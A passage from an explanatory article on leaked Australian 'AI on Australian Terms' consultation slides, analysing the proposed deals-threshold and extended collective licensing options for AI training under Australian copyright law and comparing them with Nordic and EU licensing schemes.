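# Opt-out AI training proposals in Australia's leaked "AI on Australian Terms" documents

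## What Senator Pocock tabled and what Australian copyright law says now

In September 2026 the Australian government was consulting on two ways to let artificial intelligence (AI) companies train their models on copyright material without asking every owner. Under the deals-threshold option, a company that had struck enough deals with rights holders (copyright owners, such as authors, composers, publishers and record labels) could also train on everyone else's material. Under the collective-licence option, the company would get licences from bodies that represent rights holders, licences that would also cover others in the same industry who had never joined those bodies. Under either option, owners who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it.

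The plans became public when David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, tabled screenshots of them in the Senate, formally presenting them for the public record. The screenshots showed confidential consultation slides titled "AI on Australian Terms". Press reports number the two options in opposite orders, so it is safer to refer to them by name.

### The slides and their date

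The slides are consultation material. The Attorney-General's Department put the two options to rights-holder groups in September, according to International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), which relies on reporting by the national broadcaster, the ABC. The department is responsible for copyright policy and would normally prepare a change to the law. But the options are not a bill, and no report describes them as a cabinet decision. Until Parliament passes a law, an AI company's legal position in Australia is the same as it was before Pocock tabled the slides.

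Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's office responded that consultation continues on options that give creators control and fair pay. Ministers deny that they are weakening copyright. The press reports do not mention anyone in government disputing that the slides are genuine.

Pocock almost certainly tabled the documents on Tuesday 15 September 2026. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reported that he tabled them "on Tuesday" of that week in an article that was online by Thursday 17 September. The same article mentions an interview in which an OpenAI executive complained about Australian copyright law, which Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) covered on the morning of 15 September, Sydney time. A letter to the Prime Minister from News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association, and other industry bodies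 also cites, in a footnote, an ABC story of 16 September with "Leaked Copyright Reforms" in its headline.

The leak happened before October, although some accounts place it in that month. VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026), published on 2 October, already refers to the leaked proposal. By then the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, the union for journalists and performers, was criticising the government for meeting OpenAI and Anthropic executives only days after the leak. The date of 15 September comes from press reports, not from Hansard, the official transcript of what senators said.

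### What the slides contain

Both options appear under a list of "key principles". According to Information Age, these include compensation, control and "certainty for all stakeholders", with AI companies named among the stakeholders. International Business Times UK also lists penalties for companies that ignore an opt-out and protections for Indigenous cultural knowledge. Those protections matter because copyright often suits such knowledge poorly. A story or design that a community has held for many generations may have no identifiable author, and any copyright in it may have expired long ago, so an opt-out that only a copyright owner can exercise would do little to protect it.

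The word "unprotected" in the coverage could mislead. Reporters who write that companies could train on "unprotected" material mean material that is still in copyright but whose owner has put no technical barrier in the way.

The two main accounts of the slides do not fully agree. Information Age describes the material covered by the deals-threshold option as Australian, while International Business Times UK describes it under both options as online material, which would be a much larger pool. Under the collective-licence option, Information Age reports that AI companies would sign deals with rights-holder organisations and collecting societies (bodies that license many owners' works together and share out the fees). International Business Times UK reports that the companies would either deal with such societies or pay a central body.

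Outside groups describe other variants. The News/Media Alliance letter mentions donations into a funding pool. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry organisations, wrote to the Prime Minister on 2 November about statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and "licensing quotas". Some of these may be separate ideas under discussion in Canberra, and some may be loose descriptions of the same slides. Most of the people now arguing about the document probably know it only second-hand, so little can be concluded from its finer wording.

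The reports do not specify how many deals would count as enough, or how large a deal would have to be. They also don't identify the technical measures that would qualify as digital protection, the size of the penalties, or who would impose them. Nor do they explain what would happen to works that AI companies have already copied, or whether an owner who opts out late could do anything about a model already trained on the work. The slides may answer some of these questions, but it is at least as likely that the department had not settled them.

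### What the law says today

Copyright in Australia arises automatically. Once a writer has saved a chapter or a band has recorded a song, the Copyright Act 1968 gives the owner exclusive rights in it, including the right to copy it. Australia has no copyright register and charges no fee, and the © symbol is optional. Owners are therefore protected without doing anything, and anyone else who wants to copy the work must get permission or find an exception that fits. Pocock had this default in mind when he told the Senate that the proposal "flips the protection on copyright". The Act also protects foreign works under treaties, which is one reason American publishers write to an Australian prime minister about it.

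Training an AI model involves copying at several stages. A developer downloads text, images or recordings, stores them in a dataset, and runs them through the model, often more than once, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Mondaq's *Australia's position on AI and copyright* notes that such datasets usually contain digital copies of books, films and music, and that training on them within Australia requires the copyright holders' authorisation. The copying is enough for the Act to apply, whether or not the finished model has "learned" as a human does.

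The exceptions are narrow. Australia has a system called fair dealing, under which a person may use a work without permission only if the use is fair and also serves one of the purposes named in the Act. Those purposes include:

- research or study
- criticism or review
- parody or satire
- reporting news
- giving legal advice

The research or study exception looks the most promising for an AI developer, but the Act ties it to how much is copied. It deems copying a certain share of a work's pages or words to be fair, whereas a training dataset typically includes a very large number of whole works.

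A text and data mining exception would add to this list. It would let people copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without the owner's permission.

Australian courts have no doctrine comparable to US fair use, which has no closed list of purposes and lets a court find almost any kind of use fair if the circumstances support it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court found that training AI on books was fair use. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* reports that training on lawfully acquired books did not itself breach copyright, but using pirated copies did.

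Companies can legally train AI in Australia on copyrighted content if they have the owners' permission. Information Age's statement that AI firms have been unable to train legally in the country on Australian content is true only of training without licences. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, has said, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

### Where the copying happens

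Copyright law is territorial, and the Australian Act covers copying done in Australia. If a company copies a Sydney novelist's book onto servers in Virginia, American law decides whether the company infringed. The novelist may well have a claim, but the company could plead fair use.

This produces an odd result, which Legal 500's *Australia's AI Copyright Challenges* (2026) points out: a developer can train a model offshore and then deploy it in Australia. Running a finished model does not require the original dataset, so a data centre that only answers users' questions avoids most of the copying that training involves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed a deal to lease part of a proposed data-centre hub in Queensland. Unless the law changes, Information Age reports, the company is expected to run Claude there and not to train it. (The Act still applies to what a model produces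 in Australia. If it generates a substantial part of somebody's song lyrics for a user in Melbourne, that is a new copy and a separate legal question.)

So the leaked options have less bearing on whether AI models are trained on Australian works at all than on whether, and on what terms, that training may happen in Australia. Amending Australia's Copyright Act or leaving it alone would not determine whether developers can copy those works in California. The government could perhaps set conditions on selling foreign-trained models in Australia, but that would be a different kind of law from either option as the press describes them.

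Anthropic told the government that a proposed US$15 billion investment was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", according to a Treasury briefing note described in Mondaq's *The Copyright Stalemate Deepens As Albanese Centralises AI Policy*. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told *The Australian* that the company could not build a training centre in Australia under existing copyright law.

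### How the proposals came about

The government already had a forum for this debate, a standing group on copyright and AI that the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, announced in December 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* page lists the organisations that have taken part or expressed interest. The list includes collecting societies, publishers, broadcasters, libraries, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

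The present dispute began on 5 August 2025, when the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, published an interim report on data and digital technology. In it, the Commission suggested a new fair dealing exception for text and data mining. According to Mondaq, the Commission said the exception could cover AI training and other kinds of analysis that look for patterns and trends in a body of material. In 2013 the Australian Law Reform Commission had argued that text and data mining should not count as infringement because it is "non-expressive", meaning that a computer extracts information from the works, and copyright protects expression, not information. The government of the day did not adopt that proposal.

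Creative industries objected strongly to the 2025 version, and Rowland ruled it out on 26 October in a media release, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. She described the exception as one that would let AI developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". The main political dispute over the September slides is now whether they bring back the same exception under another name.

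Rowland did not promise to leave the law as it was, however. The same release gave the reference group three subjects to work on: licensing, the status of material that AI helps to generate, and cheaper ways to enforce small claims. On licensing, the group was to consider whether the Copyright Act should contain a new paid collective scheme for AI or whether voluntary deals would do. The group met on 28 October, and the department promised its members a consultation paper soon afterwards. It must have arrived within weeks, because Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) dates from December. (Copyright Agency is the collecting society for text and images.)

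Mondaq describes three licensing models in this consultation:

- A statutory licence, under which the Act itself would permit the copying in return for a fair fee. The licence would be compulsory, so rights holders would receive payment but could not refuse.
- Collective licensing, in which one or more bodies such as Copyright Agency would negotiate on behalf of groups of rights holders and distribute the money.
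- Voluntary licensing, which is the current arrangement. AI companies negotiate directly with rights holders, and a rights holder can decline.

Neither of the September options exactly matches a model on this list. The collective-licence option resembles the second model but also covers people who never joined the negotiating body. The deals-threshold option has no obvious forerunner on the list. It starts with voluntary deals, like the third model, but then allows a company to use the work of people who have made no deal with it.

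In the meantime, the government repeated in its reply to a Senate inquiry into AI that it was not considering a text and data mining exception, as Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) reported on 1 April. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers. Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to official notes quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*.

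According to the Treasury note that became public in July, Anthropic wanted certainty about what it might owe to rights holders. It told the government that it could negotiate with the large ones, but that there was also a "long tail" of small rights holders whom it could not readily identify and license individually. This helps to explain why officials would draw up options like the two in the slides, which both give a company access to the small rights holders' work without requiring it to find them.

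Also in July, two months before the tabling, Pocock claimed that ministers were considering a copyright carve-out in exchange for at least $50 billion of data-centre investment and about $350 million a year for a creative-sector fund. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal", and the government rejected his account, Australasian Lawyer reports. Josephine Johnston, the chief executive of Copyright Agency, objected that such a fund would leave creators dependent on the priorities of future governments and the generosity of technology companies. This allegation is easy to confuse with the September slides, but accounts of the slides contain neither dollar figure. The funding pool in the News/Media Alliance letter may come from the earlier allegation.

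In the middle of that month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that his own office would take charge of AI policy. He also promised that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including control over "the price and value of their work". He added, "Anything less, is theft." Creative groups have quoted this promise back to him ever since. In a commentary on 16 July, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) called it the clearest statement so far on the subject and said the details were still missing.

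The slides provided some of those details two months later. Albanese was due to fly to the United States that week for talks with technology companies.

### Whether a bill exists

The available reporting up to early December 2026 mentions no bill to enact either option. The Digital Creators Coalition wrote on 2 November that the government had released no legislative text, and Legal 500 wrote on 16 November that the government was still consulting on licensing. UA.News' *Artists from Albanese’s district oppose AI opt-out model*, which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, says draft bills are expected by the end of the year and debate in Parliament in 2027. The copyright changes would be part of a wider package on AI, data centres, energy and the economy.

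Two other developments late in the year left copyright law unchanged. On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies, those that build the most advanced models, covering independent testing of models and the reporting of incidents. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence then published its final report with 46 recommendations, including new mechanisms to compensate copyright holders and a call for companies that train models in Australia to be open about the data they use. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 2 December, points out that the recommendations do not change current law and that any reform would still have to go through the usual legislative and regulatory steps.

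## Training on all unprotected work once enough deals are struck

Under the deals-threshold option, an AI company would first negotiate paid licences with some rights holders, as it can today. Once it had signed enough of them, the law would let it train on everyone else's unprotected work without contacting the owners or agreeing on a price. It would still need a licence from the owner to train on work that the owner had digitally protected.

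Press accounts agree on this outline but word the condition differently. Information Age writes that companies would need financial deals with "enough rights companies". International Business Times UK refers to "a set number of deals", and Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) refers to a "minimum number of agreements". A "set number" suggests a simple count, but the journalists may have been paraphrasing a vaguer slide.

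Of these three, only International Business Times UK reports that the option involves "no further payment to creators". If that is right, a photographer without a deal would get nothing when a qualifying company trained on their pictures. The other two accounts mention no payment to creators without deals under this option, which is consistent with the claim but does not confirm it.

### What "enough" could mean

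Parliament would have to define "enough", or leave that to a minister or regulator. The threshold could, for example, be based on the number of deals, the money paid, the share of works covered, or the coverage in each creative industry.

The number of deals is the easiest measure to check, but a plain count treats a contract with a small-town newspaper like a contract with News Corp, and it works badly for collective deals. Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspapers, represents 107 publishers and 237 papers, according to a column in Dubbo Photo News by Rod Sims, who chaired the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) from 2011 to 2022. A contract with the association could count as one deal or as 107. If it counted as one, a company short of the required number would do better to approach publishers separately, and small publishers would lose the advantage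 of bargaining together. If it counted as 107, that one contract might supply most of the deals the company needed.

A test based on money would make token contracts less useful, since each would add little to the total. But one big payment to one media group could satisfy the test. Somebody would also have to inspect confidential contracts and decide how to treat payment in kind, such as free use of an AI company's software.

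The share of works covered comes closest to what people probably care about, which is how much of the material the company has permission to use. But without a copyright register nobody knows the total, and if reaching the threshold let the company train on all online material, including foreign work, almost any set of Australian deals would cover only a tiny fraction of it. The threshold could instead measure the share of the company's own training data. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has suggested that developers could "disclose, summarise or keep auditable records" of that data, as Piper Alderman reports. However, the committee suggested this for transparency, and a threshold would require a list of the data before the company copied anything.

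The last possibility is to require a minimum level of coverage in each industry. This would stop a company from signing deals only with news publishers and then training on the country's unprotected music. The government would also have to define the industries and set a level that a company could reach in fields such as photography, where many rights holders work alone.

The choice of test matters because the same deals can pass one and fail another. In an invented example, Australia has 10 million works in four industries, and a company has signed 30 deals costing $60 million in total.

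| Industry (invented figures) | Works in existence | Deals signed | Works covered | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 6,000,000 | 24 | 4,200,000 | 70% |
| Photographs | 3,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Songs | 800,000 | 4 | 600,000 | 75% |
| Books | 200,000 | 2 | 50,000 | 25% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 30 | 4,850,000 | 48.5% |

The company would pass a threshold set at 25 deals or at $50 million. It would narrowly miss a threshold of half of all works, and would clearly fail a requirement to cover 30% of each industry, because it has licensed only a quarter of the books and none of the photographs.

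If the law used the count, the company could train on the other 5.15 million works, except any that their owners had protected. If owners had protected a tenth of them, that would leave about 4.6 million works whose owners the company had not paid, including 2.7 million photographs (assuming photographers protected their work at the same rate as everyone else).

A different company might sign only four deals, each with a representative body in one industry, for $20 million. If those deals covered 55% of all works and at least 40% in each industry, the company would fail the tests for number of deals and money but pass both coverage tests.

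Even "share of works" is ambiguous. In the example, the company has licensed about 69% of the written works if an article and a book each count as one. But if the average article has 600 words and the average book has 80,000, the company has licensed only a third of the words, because most of the words are in books and it has licensed few books. The number of words arguably matters more for training a language model.

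Whichever measure Parliament chose, it would also have to define what counts as a deal. An AI company can pay a newspaper to show current stories in a chatbot's answers without buying any right to train on the archive. Nothing in the press reports rules out counting such a contract towards the deals needed to allow training on everyone else's work, though that would be odd.

### Which deals a company would sign first

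If agreements made before the new law counted, Google and OpenAI might start some way towards the threshold without paying any Australian creator more. Williams (2026), in *Australia backs AI licensing under copyright rules*, reported that speakers at an industry event in Canberra in March pointed to agreements between Google and the news agency AAP, and between OpenAI and both *The Guardian* and News Corp. If contracts signed abroad counted too, the companies would start even closer to the threshold.

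After that, the order in which a company sought deals would depend on how the law measured "enough". If the law counted deals, the company would look for rights holders who would sign quickly and cheaply, whether or not it had much use for their work. If the law counted money spent, the company would probably spend on the content it wanted most, which it might well have bought anyway. If the law counted the share of works licensed, the company would look for the most works per dollar, in large image libraries, newspaper archives and record catalogues. If the law set a minimum for each industry, the company would go to the cheapest rights holder, or group of them, big enough to meet the minimum in each one.

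None of these approaches gives the company much reason to contact an individual novelist or illustrator. In a letter to the Prime Minister, News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories complain of a system in which only "the lucky few" get to negotiate. That seems likely under most versions of the option. An industry test might be an exception if it set a high minimum, since a company could then have to deal with a body that represented individuals.

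Bargaining power would also change. A company that wants to train in Australia on a publisher's archive currently needs that publisher's agreement. If the price is too high, the company can do without the archive, train overseas, or copy the archive anyway and risk a lawsuit. The publisher's position is not always strong, but it can refuse, and its refusal does not make other publishers' work free.

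Under the deals-threshold option, a company that had not yet qualified would need some deals, but rarely one with a particular publisher. If it had to sign 25 and several hundred publishers were willing, it could replace any that asked for too much with a cheaper one, and prices would drift towards the lowest amount that 25 of them would accept. A publisher would also know that refusing might leave it with nothing, because the company could qualify without it and then use its unprotected work.

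The deal that takes a company over the threshold would also give it access to all unprotected work, which could be worth far more than the content in the deal itself. A rights holder could charge for that access only if the company had no one else to sign with. The company would nearly always have alternatives if the threshold were a simple count of deals, but it might not under an industry test. If it had to cover most recorded music, and a few labels owned most of it, each of those labels would have something close to a veto.

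Once a company had struck enough deals to qualify, it would have little reason to pay for unprotected work. Owners could regain some leverage only by digitally protecting their work and selling access, so their leverage would depend on how practical protection is. Existing partners could also lose out. Licences often run for a fixed term, so a company that had to meet the threshold only once could let its deals lapse and keep the permission. Parliament could prevent this by requiring companies to have current deals, but that would give them less of the certainty they have asked for.

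The Digital Creators Coalition, which calls this kind of scheme "licensing quotas", predicts that the market for voluntary licences "will cease" if the government adopts its proposals. This is too strong for the deals-threshold option, because companies would have to buy some licences to qualify and would still have reasons to pay for protected archives, live news feeds and original high-quality recordings. The prediction is much more plausible for unprotected work on the open web, particularly when it belongs to a small rights holder.

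A fixed threshold would favour large AI companies. To use invented figures again, $50 million is 1% of a $5 billion training budget but half of a $100 million one. Requiring a fixed number of deals would have a similar effect, since a start-up needs lawyers for each negotiation just as OpenAI does. Large developers also have more existing deals to count towards the threshold. A high enough threshold could even benefit them by giving them a legal permission that smaller competitors couldn't afford.

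Parliament could scale the threshold to a company's revenue or spending on training. It would then need to treat related companies as one, to stop a large developer from training through a small subsidiary. A single low threshold would be simpler, but any level a start-up could meet would be trivial for a company considering a US$15 billion investment.

The threshold also can't be too demanding, because a company that finds it too expensive can train elsewhere. OpenAI told a Senate inquiry that it was open to paying Australian creatives but that any agreement had to be competitive with other jurisdictions, especially the United States, according to Head Topics' *Australian Media Companies Launch Not AI's To Take Campaign*. If US courts treat most training as fair use, the competitive price for work that a company can lawfully obtain may be close to nothing. A threshold that brought Australian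 creators serious money would then work only if companies had other reasons to train in Australia.

### The argument about the long tail

AI companies argue for something like this option roughly on the grounds that training a leading model takes an enormous range of material. They say much of it belongs to a large number of small rights holders whom nobody could license one by one, so the law has to let companies use some work without asking first.

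Anthropic made a version of this case to the parliamentary inquiry in September. In its submission, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training*, the company accepted that the government has ruled out broad copyright exceptions. It instead proposed "a narrow form of conditional approval" for training, and said it would consider conditions such as investment or support for Australian creators.

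Like the deals-threshold option, this would require a company to do something to earn the permission. But the quoted passages don't mention a minimum number of deals, and a company could meet an investment condition by building a data centre without paying any rights holders, so it would be a mistake to treat the option in the slides as Anthropic's own plan. OpenAI's request sounds broader: it asked for a framework that "allows models to learn from publicly available information" while offering rights holders opportunities to collaborate.

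#### Does training need material this broad?

iXBT's *Google и OpenAI требуют от Австралии обойти авторское право* (2026) reports that a Google government-relations manager told the inquiry they could not see how AI development could happen if the company needed everyone's permission in advance. Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told the inquiry, "You can't license the entire internet", according to IBTimes UK's *Kylie Minogue and Nick Cave's Music Used to Train AI Without Consent*.

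Bleich also argued that anyone may view and study what is online, and that AI training is essentially the same activity. If that were right, it is hard to see why the deals-threshold option should require a company to sign any deals at all.

Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, accepts part of the companies' claim. In *Technically impossible*, Neely (2026) writes that licensing everything may well be impractical for a frontier general-purpose model, but that a narrower commercial model may not need everything. His example is Trellis Data, an Australian start-up that says its own profitable models show developers can compete without weaker copyright. The example suggests that Australia could have an AI industry under the present law, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI could train their largest models in Australia on licensed data alone.

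Accepting an opt-out rule also makes it hard for a company to claim that it needs every work, because any such rule assumes that a developer can build a good model without the works that owners have protected. The gaps could be large, since owners of valuable, professionally made material have the strongest motive to protect it. The company could more convincingly argue that it needs very many works, and that leaving out the entire long tail would harm its model far more than leaving out any single work in it.

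#### Is the long tail impossible to license?

Anthropic's complaint is only about small rights holders. In the briefing passage that Mondaq quotes, Treasury officials wrote that Anthropic "purport" that this long tail gets in the way of licensing, which suggests that they were reporting the claim without endorsing it.

Sims's reply is that the number of large media companies is finite and that smaller ones can bargain together, as the members of Country Press Australia could. He adds that AI companies seem unwilling to deal with far fewer suppliers than Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two big supermarket chains, deal with regularly. In a speech that Australasian Lawyer reported, he made the same comparison with Spotify and Netflix. (Sims gave the speech to regional newspaper publishers, and Dubbo Photo News belongs to Country Press Australia, so his audience had an interest in the answer.)

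Existing deals support him up to a point. Sims counts over 200 announced licensing deals, covering more than 8,000 media companies worldwide. That averages about 40 companies per deal, so at least some of the deals must cover large groups. Williams's list also includes a deal between Udio, which makes an AI music generator, and Merlin, which negotiates digital licences for independent record labels. In that deal, a buyer much smaller than Google reached many small rights holders through one negotiation, which is close to what AI companies say is so difficult. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, have also made arrangements with AI platforms, and the software company Canva has one with the image library Getty Images.

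These deals do not reach the whole long tail. Sims's 8,000 are media companies, with names, addresses and usually somebody who handles contracts. Much of what is on the web comes from people who have none of these, such as amateur photographers, recipe bloggers and people who once posted a long answer on a forum. The supermarket comparison does not fit them, because a farmer who wants to sell to Coles will contact Coles. Spotify is a better comparison, since even a very obscure musician can be on it, but that musician has signed up with a distributor that supplies Spotify, and the recipe blogger has no equivalent.

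It is also unclear how hard the AI companies have tried. According to APRA AMCOS, no major AI platform has sought a copyright licence in Australia in four years. APRA AMCOS licenses work for songwriters, composers and music publishers and could offer a great many works in one contract, so the absence of requests is difficult to blame on the long tail of rights holders. Another explanation is that the companies train overseas and may see no need for an Australian licence, but this also means they have not tested their claim about how hard it is to license work in Australia.

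Neely says that "technically impossible", another of Bleich's phrases, "usually means 'expensive for us'". That seems right for organised rights holders. But when a rights holder cannot be found at all, the search may cost more than any sensible price for the work, and a developer would have to run millions of such searches. This is a real problem for the companies, though a smaller one than they claim.

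#### Does it follow that the law should permit use by default?

The case for the deals-threshold option is weakest where rights holders are easy to find. A company that can't find a rights holder has a reason not to ask first, but that reason doesn't apply to a medium-sized publisher with a website and a phone number. The option, as the press describes it, treats the two alike. Once a company had qualified, it could use the publisher's unprotected work even if it had never tried to contact the publisher.

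A narrower rule would apply the default permission only to orphan works, meaning works whose owner a company had searched for and could not find. The parliamentary committee leaned toward this approach in its final report. According to Piper Alderman, the report said companies that train in Australia should have to negotiate a commercial deal where rights holders are "clearly identifiable and accessible". The committee also worried that small rights holders have little capacity to control the use of their work, and it wanted AI companies to have enough certainty to train in the country. A threshold that released companies from negotiating with identifiable publishers would be hard to reconcile with the committee's view on commercial deals.

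The difficulty of finding copyright owners also doesn't justify paying them nothing. A company could pay a collecting society or a fund on behalf of owners it hasn't found, and the government's other option relies on a similar arrangement. If International Business Times UK is right that no further payment would be required, the deals-threshold option would spare AI companies the search for the many small owners but leave those owners unpaid.

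Some opponents would rather wait. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that no market failure justifies intervention, and quotes a warning to the Indian government from Nasscom, India's technology industry association, that legislation might displace deals that were "quietly working". Pocock's dissent from the committee's report recommended leaving copyright law unchanged for three years while the authorities enforce existing protections.

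Waiting would show whether collective deals like Merlin's spread to other industries. It might show much less about Australia, because the major developers can keep training overseas. The deals that Sims counts are also partly a result of legal risk. He notes that rights holders have brought over 150 cases against AI companies in the United States, and a company with a lawsuit pending has a strong reason to buy a licence. Under the deals-threshold option, a company that qualified would no longer face that risk in Australia for unprotected work.

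## Collecting-society licences that also cover non-members

The collective-licence option would also spare an AI company from searching for every small rights holder, but it puts a collecting society between the company and the owners. As Information Age describes it, the option has four steps:

1. An AI company signs a deal with a collecting society or another organisation of rights holders.
2. That organisation gives the company access to its members' music, text or other work.
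3. The law extends the access to work by people in the same industry who are not members.
4. Owners who have digitally protected their work stay outside the licence.

Presumably the society would share the company's money among members and non-members, but neither of the two main press accounts explains how a non-member's share would be calculated or paid.

Only International Business Times UK mentions the "central body" that companies could pay instead of dealing with the societies. If the body were an office that the societies ran together, the two accounts would describe nearly the same scheme. If it were a separate route with a standard fee, the societies would lose most of their bargaining power and could no longer turn a company down on their members' behalf, because the company could pay the central body instead. But "central body" may be a paraphrase of something longer on the slide.

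The idea predates September. The technology industry association AIIA (2025) listed three licensing options from the government's October 2025 consultation paper in its submission, and the third was "a new extended collective licensing scheme". Mondaq's later summary called this model simply "collective licensing", which makes the September option look newer than it is. Under extended collective licensing, a representative society negotiates a licence and the law extends it to non-members, who may usually opt out. The September collective-licence option fits that description, at least in Information Age's version.

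News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories read it the same way. They object to "a vague form of Extended Collective Licensing system", and cite a Kluwer Copyright Blog post of 24 September by Rita Matulionyte, a copyright scholar at Macquarie University in Sydney. In the abstract of a June lecture, *AI, Copyright and Collective Licensing*, Matulionyte (2026) had summarised the appeal of such schemes, which would arguably pay rights holders while giving developers a "one-stop shop" for licences. In Australia, developers would probably have to deal with several societies, since different ones license songs, recordings, text and film.

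### One songwriter under four schemes

Four kinds of scheme are easy to confuse because in each one an AI company pays a single organisation instead of thousands of copyright owners, but they affect non-members very differently. Suppose a songwriter in Hobart has put 40 songs on her website and has never joined APRA AMCOS, and an AI company wants to train a music generator on her songs.

| Scheme | Can the company use her songs without asking her? | Can she refuse? | What does she get? |
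|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | No | Yes, by doing nothing | Nothing, unless she joins or makes her own deal |
| Extended collective licence | Yes, once a society has agreed terms | Yes, by opting out | A share of the fee, if the society finds her |
| Statutory licence | Yes, once the company has promised fair payment | No | A share of the fee, if the society finds her |
| Levy-funded pool | Yes, if the law gives permission in return for the levy | Only if the law says so | Whatever the pool's rules give her |

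Voluntary collective licences for AI already exist. According to Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI*, businesses have been able since May 2025 to pay for their staff to put news articles into prompts for workplace AI tools, and the agency planned to add other content that its members had authorised. That use is very different from training a model. A British scheme comes closer to training. Copyright Agency (2026) told its members in March that the Publishers' Licensing Society had just launched the first stage of a collective licence for generative AI and was inviting publishers to opt in, so publishers that did not respond would not be covered.

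An extended licence reverses the default for a songwriter who does nothing. Once the society and the AI company have agreed terms, the licence covers her 40 songs unless she opts out, even if she has never heard of the deal. She also loses the right to sue the company for using them as the licence allows.

A statutory licence goes further, and Australian schools have used one for decades. Copyright Agency explains in its response to the consultation paper that, under the education licence, a school or university gives the society a notice undertaking to pay "equitable remuneration". The institution can then copy text and images from almost any source before the amount is known. If the two sides can't agree on the amount, the Copyright Tribunal can set it.

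The main commercial difference between extended and statutory licences is whether a company needs agreement before it uses the material. Under an extended licence, a society that thinks an offer is too low can refuse it, and the company then has no licence. Under a statutory licence, the company can go ahead without agreement and argue about the price later. Large owners can also opt out of an extended licence and make their own deals. The law firm Thomson Geer, summarising the consultation paper, notes that no compulsory licence for the same material would weaken their negotiating position.

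A levy-funded pool does not tie payment to use. Some European countries put a levy on products that people use for private copying and share the proceeds among rights holders. Johan Axhamn, a legal scholar at Lund University in Sweden, reports that others have proposed something similar for AI training, with no right to opt out, but he prefers extended licensing (*Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, 2025).

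The creators' fund that caused an argument in July belongs in this group. Mondaq describes a government-managed fund that AI companies would pay into in exchange for access to training data. Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* reports that the companies would make annual payments on something like a subscription model and get a text and data mining exemption in return. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* instead suggests requiring companies to get a permit to train and paying creators from a separate fund. It separates the two so that nobody has to match a dataset's contents to a list of people to pay.

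Such a fund would be much easier to run, but it could pay the songwriter nothing when a company had used all her songs, and give a grant to someone whose work no company had used. Whether such payments would be a tax or fair compensation is a constitutional question. If the "central body" in the slides is a fund like this, the collective-licence option is not an extended collective licence for companies that choose to pay into the fund.

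#### "The same industry"

Information Age's phrase for the non-members whom the licence would reach is people "in the same industry". That is looser than the usual rule. Screenrights' *Extended Collective Licensing* describes a licence that the law extends to owners of copyright "in the same category of material". (Screenrights is the collecting society for film and television.)

If the songwriter recorded the songs herself, she probably owns the copyrights in both the songs and the recordings. APRA AMCOS licenses songs, while the Phonographic Performance Company of Australia licenses recordings. Under the usual rule, a deal with APRA AMCOS would cover her melodies and lyrics but not her recordings. A rule about "the music industry" might extend that deal to her recordings too, even though APRA AMCOS has no role in pricing them.

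Many people whose work is online are not in a creative industry. A plumber who has written 50 pages of advice about blocked drains, for example, owns the copyright in them. Copyright Agency licenses text, so it could perhaps claim to represent the plumber, but the two are hardly in the same industry. The option therefore suits songwriters, photographers and small publishers much better than it suits other small copyright owners.

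### Safeguards in the Nordic countries and the EU

Extended licensing began in the early 1960s, when Nordic public broadcasters had a problem similar to the one AI companies describe. Axhamn writes that they had agreements with the music societies, but checking whether the writer of every song was a member would have cost too much. So they broadcast the songs without checking. The societies accepted this and promised to cover any claims from non-members, including foreign ones. Broadcasting non-members' songs was still infringement, and the broadcasters risked criminal penalties.

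The broadcasters first asked for a compulsory licence. Rights holders' organisations and the committee drafting the law rejected it, partly because they thought broadcasters had the resources to find non-members or negotiate through the societies. Both sides accepted the extended licence as a compromise. In the 1980s the Nordic countries applied the model to photocopying in schools and added most of the protections that are now standard.

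Article 12 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) gave the model a common legal basis in the EU. It allows member states to have extended licences but does not oblige them to, and it confines the licences to well-defined areas where asking each owner is so onerous and impractical that a deal is unlikely. Together, the Nordic laws and Article 12 protect non-members in five main ways.

Article 12 of the directive requires a collecting society to be "sufficiently representative" of owners of that type of work and of the rights in question before its licences can cover non-members. It need not represent a majority. Wolters Kluwer's *The new copyright directive* points to a recital, a passage explaining the law's purpose, that allows only collective management organisations under EU rules to run these licences. This could cause difficulty in Sweden, where trade unions and other bodies sometimes run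 them. The Australian option seems looser, because Information Age refers to "rights holder organisations" as well as collecting societies. A trade association might represent an industry well but have no system for paying thousands of non-members.

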